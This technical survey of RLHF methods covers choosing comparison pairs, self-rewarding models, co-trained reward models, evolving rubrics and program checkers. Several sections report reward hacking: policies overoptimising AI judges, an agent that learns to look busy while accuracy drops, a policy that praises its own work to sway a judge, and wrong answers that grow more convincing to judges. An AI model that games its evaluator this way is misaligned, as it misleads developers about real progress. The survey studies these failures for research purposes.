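Some unfamiliar outputs may be harmful as well as poor. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines exploration bonuses with a limit on the policy's expected cost, which can stand for harm. Its guarantees do not require the initial data to cover good behaviour. But the limit applies to the average cost, so an individual output can still exceed it.

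## Which outputs should be labelled and compared?

An exploration bonus changes what the policy produces. Without changing the policy, developers can also choose which of its outputs labellers compare, how much weight to give each comparison, and which outputs to add from other sources.

### The best against the worst

A common rule is to sample several responses to a prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe that uses this rule in *RLHF Workflow*. The policy generates eight responses, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a lower temperature gives more weight to likely words). A reward model ranks them, and the top and bottom responses form a pair for DPO.

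If a labeller judges that pair, the rule helps a collapsed policy a little. In the earlier example, the reward model underrates the better response, B, and the policy almost always produces A at β = 0.1. If B appears among the eight responses, it ranks last and is therefore always in the pair. This gives about 2.7 useful comparisons per 1,000 labels, four times as many as random pairs would. But in Dong and colleagues' recipe, the same fixed reward model both selects the pair and labels the winner. It would label A the winner, and training on that label would reinforce the mistake.

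The rule also leaves out responses with middling scores. If a third response scores lower than B, it replaces B in the pair whenever it appears.

Dong and colleagues derive the rule from a theory with two policies, one that exploits the existing labels and one that explores nearby outputs where new labels would be most informative. A neural network has no simple formula for "most informative", so they use the best and worst of eight samples. Always taking the best, or always the worst, of n samples moves the output distribution by at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for eight samples, while switching from the collapsed policy to B requires moving it 8 nats.

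Raising the sampling temperature can produce rarer outputs. Sampling at temperature 2 takes the square root of the odds, which raises B's probability from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 56. At 0.7, it falls to about 1 in 92,000. A language model applies the temperature to every token, though, so a high setting also produces more nonsense.

Dong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. It scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for DPO on a fixed dataset. The same method scored 20.7% with a different reward model, so the result depended heavily on that choice. Dong and colleagues did not test the pairing rule separately.

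Wolf and colleagues left open whether a policy can safely continue from the previous round if developers keep all the old labels. Dong and colleagues continued the policy this way, with the supervised model as a fixed reference, and saw no loss compared with restarting. This is mild evidence that missing labels or a moving reference caused the failures in Wolf and colleagues' continued runs. But the test lasted three rounds and did not measure the true reward.

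### Does choosing pairs beat chance?

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule against random pairs in online DPO. The rule keeps the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. The tests covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. The rule didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

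Selecting pairs helped most where training was fragile. Training Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its average accuracy on seven standard tests by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, its accuracy barely changed. The random runs varied by more than these average drops, so a few disastrous runs probably account for most of the loss. This loss of general ability is a different problem from settling on a second-best answer.

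Querying where reward models disagree has a mixed record too. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, let a reward model choose 4,096 comparisons of Reddit summaries to learn from, each time picking one of 16 random candidates. They tried three rules:

- Pick the pair on which the predicted choice is closest to 50%.
- Pick a random member of an ensemble and take the pair that it scores highest.
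- Pick the pair on which the ensemble's predictions vary most.

None did significantly better than random choice over five runs.

A reward model's prediction may be near 50% because the model lacks data or because people are split. If people are split, another label adds little information. Disagreement between an ensemble's members should distinguish these two cases. Gleave and Irving tested this with a fully trained reward model as the labeller, so that they knew the right probabilities. They found a correlation of at most 0.36 between disagreement and actual error, and they suspect that the members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained language model.

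Christiano and colleagues' ensembles, by contrast, were trained from scratch, and by Gleave and Irving's count they reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the robot and Atari tasks. Asghari and colleagues had more success with language models. They chose among fresh responses from the policy, whereas Gleave and Irving chose from an existing collection.

How much choosing pairs can help also depends on how narrow the policy is. In the A and B example at β = 0.5, 280 of 1,000 random pairs are already useful, and choosing the best possible pair from 16 responses per prompt raises this to about 950. At β = 0.1, the same method gives only about 5 useful pairs. Choosing pairs is therefore least necessary when outputs are varied, and most labels are still wasted when they aren't.

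### Outputs the policy did not write

If the policy almost never produces B, a human can demonstrate it. Pairing one such demonstration with A makes every label on that prompt useful. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, demonstrations enabled agents to make progress in games where preferences alone had failed.

If people compare human demonstrations with a model's outputs and usually prefer the demonstrations, the reward model can predict their choices by recognising who wrote the text, without learning what makes it better. Tien and colleagues' robots failed similarly after their reward models learned features that happened to predict the labels. Drawing outputs from several sources and including some bad human answers makes this shortcut less reliable.

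In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020), Reddy and colleagues constructed cases specially for labelling. They trained a model to predict how an environment responds to actions, then searched for imagined behaviour whose labels would be most informative. People can judge dangerous actions safely this way because the agent never has to carry them out. In a navigation task and a car-racing game with simulated users, the learned rewards transferred to new starting conditions better than those from earlier methods.

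Text is easier to produce, because writing an answer doesn't require a model of the world. Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs might be more informative than those already in a dataset. For example, if every summary opens with the same stock phrase, developers could delete the phrase from a copy of one summary and have labellers compare the two versions. The versions are otherwise identical, so the label reflects only the effect of the phrase. This method only works for features that someone has thought to vary.

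### Reweighting old comparisons

When new labels are too expensive, developers can change how much the old ones count. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama do this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They refit the reward model to the original comparisons and give each one the weight

w = π(y₁|x) π(y₂|x) / (π_old(y₁|x) π_old(y₂|x)),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the responses and π is the current one. The labeller's chance of preferring y₁ doesn't depend on who wrote it, so it cancels out of the ratio.

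With unlimited data, fitting to the weighted comparisons gives the same reward model as fitting to new ones, provided the old policy could have produced everything the current one does. Language models formally meet this condition because they give every response some probability, but a finite dataset can still lack the responses the current policy tends to produce. Dong and colleagues note that in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the trained policy's responses became on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the starting model. A collection of 100,000 old comparisons is unlikely to contain any of them. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove reflects this problem, since it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

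To keep a few comparisons from dominating, they flatten the weights in all their language-model experiments by capping each ratio at about 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 1.002, and a comparison that has become a million times less likely keeps 98.6% of its weight. The refitted reward model therefore trains on almost the same objective as before.

The method still beat standard training. With a larger reward model as the judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries won against the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9%, averaged over three runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries and from 66.1% to 69.5% on chat.

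Much of this gain probably has another cause. At each refit the method also moves the reference policy of the KL penalty to the latest policy. A single-run comparison separates the two changes:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, moving reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the reference alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which each output is a pair of numbers and the reward model has four hidden units. The researchers used the weights without flattening there, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages while standard training stalled.

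Even exact weights aim to make the reward model accurate on the outputs the policy produces now, which may not help the policy move away from them. In the earlier example of one-page and two-page summaries, the reward model gives 0.56 points per page when fitted equally to both lengths. Reweighting towards a policy that writes two pages lowers this to 0.45. This makes the two-page score exactly right but the one-page score less accurate, and the policy keeps writing two pages.

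### Using comparisons to replace bad demonstrations

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) considers labellers who often make mistakes, both in writing demonstrations and in judging outputs. With DPO, a small β then lets the policy overoptimise the mistaken preferences, while a large β keeps it too close to a supervised model trained on mistaken demonstrations.

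Their alternative uses the comparisons to edit the supervised dataset:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the other half, so that it cannot repeat mistakes it has memorised.
3. Ask labellers to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
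5. Train a new model on the edited dataset, starting again from the pretrained model.

Ye and colleagues used small language models as unreliable labellers for larger ones in mathematics, database programming and safe instruction-following. DPO improved little or not at all on supervised training and sometimes made the model worse, while label refinement improved it in all four settings. Refinement again did better after two rounds with human labellers, who had a minute or two to write each demonstration and at most a minute for each comparison. Replacing demonstrations without asking a labeller made the models worse, so even poor judgements were useful. When demonstrations and comparisons were both reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

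The design also helps guard against narrowing. One side of each comparison comes from the dataset, so a narrow model cannot at first fill both sides with the same kind of answer. If the demonstrations include B and labellers prefer it, the next model learns it. This protection weakens as model answers replace human ones. Ye and colleagues compared refinement only with DPO, not with a pipeline that has a separate, regularly retrained reward model.

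### What survives endless selection?

Label refinement is one case of curation, in which people select a model's outputs and the next model trains on the selection. With Bradley-Terry choices between random pairs, one round changes the probability of an output x as follows:

new probability = old probability × 2 × (chance that x beats a random output).

If people follow the true rewards in the A and B example, B starts at 1 in 3,000 and beats A 73% of the time, so it grows by about 46% a round and overtakes A in round 21. This assumes unlimited samples, so even a very rare B takes part in every round. With 1,000 pairs a round, B could easily disappear by chance before overtaking A.

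Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, add a second selector. An Owner, such as the developer, filters outputs for training, and then the Public decides which of the new model's outputs to keep and share. They describe three outcomes:

- If both sides have the same favourite outputs, only those survive, in the proportions in which the first model produced them.
- If their favourites overlap, only the shared ones survive.
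- If they have no favourites in common, the Owner's favourites survive, and the Public's preferences only decide which of them.

In each case everything else disappears exponentially fast. This loss of variety is premature convergence only if it happens before the loop has found the best output.

Falahati and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem: when the two sides' favourites differ, no such process can keep some probability on outputs that only one side favours, give the same result if the two sides' preferences are swapped, and give a result that does not depend on the first model. They conclude that designers must choose which of these three properties to give up. Their convergence results suggest that designers have less choice, because outputs that only the Public favours vanish whenever the favourites differ. Giving up either of the other two properties would not bring those outputs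 back.

The third outcome also depends on how the Public's choices feed back. The paper's update rule passes only the Owner's selection directly to the next model. Suppose instead that both selections count fully and that each side picks from pools of eight. The Owner is a flawed reward model that puts A 0.8 points ahead, while the Public correctly puts B one point ahead. When B is rare, the Owner's stage multiplies its share by 0.48 and the Public's stage then multiplies it by 2.24, for a net gain of 8% a round. B therefore eventually wins, although the Owner prefers A.

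These models leave out the part of RLHF that causes the trap. Both reward functions are fixed rather than learned from labels, and each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly. The theory is closest to pipelines that repeatedly fine-tune on the outputs a frozen reward model scores highest. It cannot show how errors in a retrained reward model grow or shrink.

### When curation backfires

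Developers who train on another model's outputs create a further feedback loop if that model also trains on theirs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, generated data and human-selected data, some of it from the other model. The pair converges to a single stable point if the share of real data is large enough and smoothness and convexity conditions like those of performative prediction hold.

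In earlier theory, more human selection leads a model on its own to produce outputs people like better, but with two coupled models it can lead to outputs people like less. Let u be the direction in which the selected data pushes a model's parameters, and g the direction that most improves its reward. The long-run effect of slightly more selection on reward is proportional to g · Su, where the matrix S describes how the coupled models amplify or dampen a push.

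Suppose human selection makes captions much more accurate (+1) but slightly blander (−0.2), and people value accuracy and liveliness equally. The immediate effect is +0.8. An image model trained on those captions passes back 90% of the blandness each round, but none of the accuracy. The blandness builds up to ten times its original size, so the total effect is 1 − 2 = −1.

The paper's numerical example is weaker support for the same point. One of its feedback factors is about −1.64. Because the magnitude of this factor is greater than 1, repeated retraining would move away from the stable point instead of settling there.

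The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang, Wei and Zhang trained two image generators, one for people who like warm colours and one for people who like cool ones. More selected data improved the warm model when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but reduced its reward at the highest share tested in that series. As in *The Alignment Game*, the preferences stay fixed and there is no learned reward model. The practical lesson for RLHF is narrow. A developer who uses another model's outputs should have its own labellers judge them instead of relying on the choices of that model's users.

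### On-policy or off-policy?

Advocates of on-policy data argue that a reward model must be accurate on the policy's current outputs. Ziegler and colleagues got better summaries when they collected labels during training, and Dong and colleagues' iterated model clearly beat its offline counterpart. Advocates of off-policy data answer that a policy's own outputs are too similar to each other for the reward model to learn much from them.

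*AIR* (2025) describes a direct test. For each instruction, the researchers collected four responses from an 8-billion-parameter supervised model and four from other models. They built training sets with the same number of pairs and the same spread of score gaps. Pairs that combined one of the model's own responses with an outside response gave the best results, beating purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. The policy was a freshly supervised model, not one that several rounds of training had narrowed, so its own outputs should have been fairly varied.

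*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) describes on-policy and off-policy data as complementary and suggests that which one matters depends on the task. On-policy data should help mostly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended writing, and the paper reports experiments that support this. Ziegler and colleagues' results fit only partly. On-policy labels made no difference to story style, as expected, but they did improve summaries, which have no single right answer.

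The disagreement narrows because different kinds of pair provide different information. Suppose the policy has learned a new response, C, that resembles nothing in the old data. Pairs of old outputs never include C, and pairs from the current policy only compare versions of C with each other. Finding out whether moving to C was a mistake therefore requires pairing an old output with one from the current policy. But improving C requires comparing slightly different versions of it, which only the current policy produces.

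In a mixed pair, the output compared with the current policy's also needs to be reasonably good, since Li and Yan's proof and the DEPO experiments both suggest that comparisons with a very weak output provide little information. The reference policy is a useful source early on, when its outputs still win some comparisons. Once they lose nearly all of them, developers need a stronger source, such as another capable model or a skilled human writer.

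## Does the problem remain when a model or a program does the judging?

The trap in the A and B example needs two things. The policy must rarely produce B, the better response, and something must keep B's score too low. Replacing human labellers changes the second condition more than the first:

| Who judges | Can B's score be too low? | Does sampling B correct it? | Can the policy stop producing B? |
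|---|---|---|---|
| A separate AI judge | Yes | Only if the judge prefers B | Yes |
| The policy itself | Yes | Only if the policy ranks B higher | Yes |
| A program | Only if the check is faulty | Not if the check is faulty | Yes |

### A separate AI judge

AI labels are cheap, so developers can collect far more of them. At β = 0.1, a collapsed policy that generates 100,000 pairs a round yields about 67 useful comparisons instead of 0.67, and the policy would escape the collapse in one round if the judge followed the true rewards. At β = 0.05, it would still take about 44 rounds on average to get one useful comparison with the same number of pairs per round.

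More labels average out chance errors but not a bias that the judge applies in every round. If that bias makes the judge prefer A to B 60% of the time, ten comparisons might still favour B by luck, but 10,000 almost certainly won't.

The type of judge matters. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached almost the highest possible reward. Their scores from a larger "gold-standard" judge also rose, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These policies had probably discovered an effective strategy, but the gold-standard judge is also a language model, so its scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the strategy was better writing or a way to get high scores from judges without writing better.

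### A policy that judges itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to score answers. Each later round had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, and the method averages the scores.
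3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

GPT-4 preferred the second model's answers to the first's on 55.5% of prompts, preferred the first's on 11.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The third model beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. The models' agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% of pairs for the first to 80.4% for the second and 81.7% for the third. But those pairs contained human-written answers, so the agreement figures don't measure how well the models judged their own answers.

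The model's answers were changing quickly, with their average length growing from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gains, since longer answers tend to get better ratings. But in a small human evaluation, the researchers themselves also judged later models to be better.

### Why the chosen and rejected answers converge

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that self-rewarding gradually loses its training signal. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds, according to an outside judge. Both answers come from the same policy, so they become more alike as it narrows. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

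−β × (1 − σ(implied reward gap)) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)).

Wang and colleagues prove that the last factor shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge. When the two answers are identical, the factor is exactly zero.

One remedy is to draw the chosen and rejected answers from different versions of the model. The current and initial models each write seven answers, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best answer is chosen, and the worst answer from either model is rejected. Training on these pairs gives a temporary "future" model, whose best answer replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. After two rounds, this method won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation.

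This restores the size of the signal but not its accuracy. Suppose the current model underrates B and the initial model produces it half the time. B then appears among the initial model's seven answers 99% of the time and becomes the rejected answer. Drawing answers from the initial model helped in the earlier A and B example because an accurate labeller judged the pair. Here, the same contrast would teach the policy to avoid B because the current model underrates it.

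*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler reward, the log-probability that the current policy gives its own answer. If the KL penalty is measured from the latest policy and β = 1, the best policy in each round squares the previous policy's odds between any two answers. A policy that starts with A at 60% and B at 40% reaches odds of 657 to 1 for A after four rounds. This works well if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but otherwise it makes the mistake permanent.

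### Wrong answers that pass

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, checked a model's judgments of its own answers against the correct answers, which the judge never saw. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The answer format suppressed reasoning to keep accuracy low. The share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

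A control that rewarded correct answers gained only about 3 percentage points, so this policy lost little accuracy by judging itself. Self-judging did more harm to the developers' measure of progress, which showed a large improvement that had not happened.

Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Even when judges from three families had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44%.

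Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer worked much better, cutting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 72% to 1.2%. When the resulting verdict was used as the training reward, the rate stayed at zero. The method needs a judge that can usually solve the problem and a definite answer to compare, so it wouldn't help judge a story.

Zhou also shows that the pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most 1 minus the accuracy. When the policy could reason, it started with 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. If accuracy fell, the gap could grow.

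Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show how training can fail when a model does the judging. Their reward was the log-probability that the policy, acting as judge, would answer "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy on mathematics problems like those used in training rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as with training on the true answers. When they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. This was overoptimisation rather than a failure to discover something better, because the policy had already found good behaviour and then lost it.

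A small amount of outside information can do more to prevent the collapse than several additional judges. Averaging the verdicts of four judges didn't prevent it. Showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented it, with only a slight decline in accuracy, and showing the answer on 10% kept accuracy stable.

### How Mutual-Taught updates both models

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* keeps the judge separate but trains it without new human labels. The policy and the reward model each have 8 billion parameters, and they take turns:

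1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.
2. The old and new policies each answer another set of prompts. The method labels the new policy's answer as the winner.
3. The reward model trains on these pairs and on the pairs from step 1, starting again from its original parameters.
4. The updated reward model guides the next policy update.

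The researchers compare this to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. The hidden quantity here is the distribution of ideal answers. Under assumptions that include unbiased labels in step 2, they argue that the policy's expected score never falls from one round to the next. But the score comes from the reward model, which is also changing, so the score can rise without the answers improving. Adding 10 points to every score, for example, would satisfy the theorem.

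The experimental evidence is stronger. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one update and 54.1% after two. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% after three updates and trained the policy on more of the data.

Not all of that 6.9-point lead comes from updating the reward model. Both methods used the original reward model for their first policy update, after which Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead. The methods also differed in learning rate and in how they selected the final policy.

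A cleaner test used each version of the reward model to train a different policy, Mistral 7B, in a single round. Mistral's win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% with the first update and 46.8% with the second. This suggests the reward model had learned something useful beyond the preferences of one policy.

### What keeps its errors from compounding?

The method has several safeguards:

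- It saves the policy every 50 steps and keeps the version that most often beats the previous policy on 2,000 prompts, according to the reward model. If the best version wins less than 60% of the time, training stops.
- It discards a pair if the older answer scores higher by more than one standard deviation.
- It restarts the reward model from its original parameters, so errors can carry over only through the data.
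- It chooses the shortest answer among those with above-average scores, which limits growth in length.

Removing the first two safeguards together lowered the policy's result by about two points. Both depend on the reward model, so neither can detect an error the reward model consistently makes, such as underrating B.

In a longer run with four policy updates, the reward model preferred the fourth policy to the third on 57.7% of prompts, even though the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 44.9% to 40.3%. The 60% threshold stopped the run and kept the third policy, but a threshold of 55%, which also sounds reasonable, would have accepted the fourth.

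In a separate test, a second full round improved both models further. The researchers restarted both models from their original parameters and used the trained versions only to generate new data. The policies that did best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment were restarted in a similar way.

### Reward models that change at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a program to keep the reward model accurate during training. The reward model sees a reference answer and scores each of the policy's solutions to a mathematics problem. At every step, the program finds one of the policy's correct solutions, and a language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then trains to score the correct version higher than the rewritten one.

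With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on five tests was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% |
| Program alone | 57.5% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% |

The fixed reward model scored 89.4% on a test of judging accuracy, but the policy still learned to exploit it, and the policy's training reward rose to nearly 1. Updating the reward model prevented this, but beat using the program alone by only half a point. The method also skips the reward model's update on any problem where the program judges none of the policy's solutions correct, so the updates add no information about problems the policy never solves.

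*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model at every step, using groups of the policy's latest answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says such joint methods keep evaluation current, but warns that the two models can settle into a new form of reward hacking. It adds that human preference data is still necessary, because purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge.

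### Rubrics that change with the policy

A rubric lists criteria that a language model uses to grade an answer. Fixed rubrics can be too strict for an early policy, as *EvoRubrics* (2026) points out, and then every answer scores low and the policy has little to learn from. Several methods therefore train a rubric writer alongside the policy:

- *EvoRubrics* updates both within each training step.
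- *EvoRubric* (2026), a different method, has one model write both answers and criteria, but keeps a base rubric, a verifier and a grader fixed.
- *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides updates between the two according to how informative the rewards are.
- *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares answers written with and without the rubric to find out which criteria the policy can meet.

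These methods help most with the plateau described earlier, where the scores are too close together, and less with missing outputs. For example, *EvoRubric* rewards criteria partly for distinguishing between answers. If every answer is A, a criterion that only B meets can't distinguish between them, so it doesn't earn that part of the reward.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model fixed and add criteria only for bad behaviour. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers and may add a penalty for a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A second model checks every answer against the penalties, and each one that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward.

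Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.39. With penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

A penalty for a habit has to be added before the habit appears in every answer. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of each group of 16 answers from each answer's reward, so the same penalty on all 16 cancels out, as with the stock phrase described earlier.

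Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, and trained a new policy. The new policy exploited the retrained reward model too, mostly through different habits. This is evidence against relying on a single repair. It is weaker evidence about fresh human labels, because the researchers chose the preferred answers using the penalties and the old reward model's scores.

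### When a program checks the answer

Suppose A is a wrong answer, B is correct, and a group of 16 answers contains one B. A reliable program scores B correctly the first time it appears, so GRPO gives that answer a large advantage and the policy immediately moves towards B. A reward model that underrated B would push the policy further away from B.

But real checkers make mistakes. Hong and colleagues tested a widely used program, Math-Verify, on 1,098 solutions. It accepted only 15 of the 549 wrong ones but rejected 204 of the 549 correct ones, often because their format was unusual. If the checker wrongly rejects B, the policy learns to avoid it, and more rounds won't correct the score.

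A reward can also measure the wrong thing. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent's reward held near 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to look busy and well organised. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a policy that inserted praise of its own work to influence an AI judge. Part of the reward therefore came from a rule-based check, which praise couldn't affect.

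Even with a perfect checker, a policy learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a selector to choose the questions predicted to be most useful, and occasionally picks one at random to keep the data varied. This avoids wasted attempts, and the policy may learn skills from easier problems that help it solve harder ones.

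In JODP (2026), the policy writes hints that help it find rewarded solutions. For example, if a hint raised the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, 56% of groups would contain a correct answer. The policy would still need to learn to solve the problem without the hint, and it might not be able to write a useful hint for a method it has never come close to using.

Variety can also disappear even when every reward is correct. Suppose a policy uses one correct method 60% of the time, another correct method 10% of the time, and gives wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning strengthens both methods, but it strengthens the first more because the policy uses it more often. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per method, the second method falls from 10% of answers to about 3% by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The earlier *RLoop* result shows a similar loss in a language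 model. This loss leaves the policy worse prepared for problems that need the second method, though it does no harm on problems that the first one solves.
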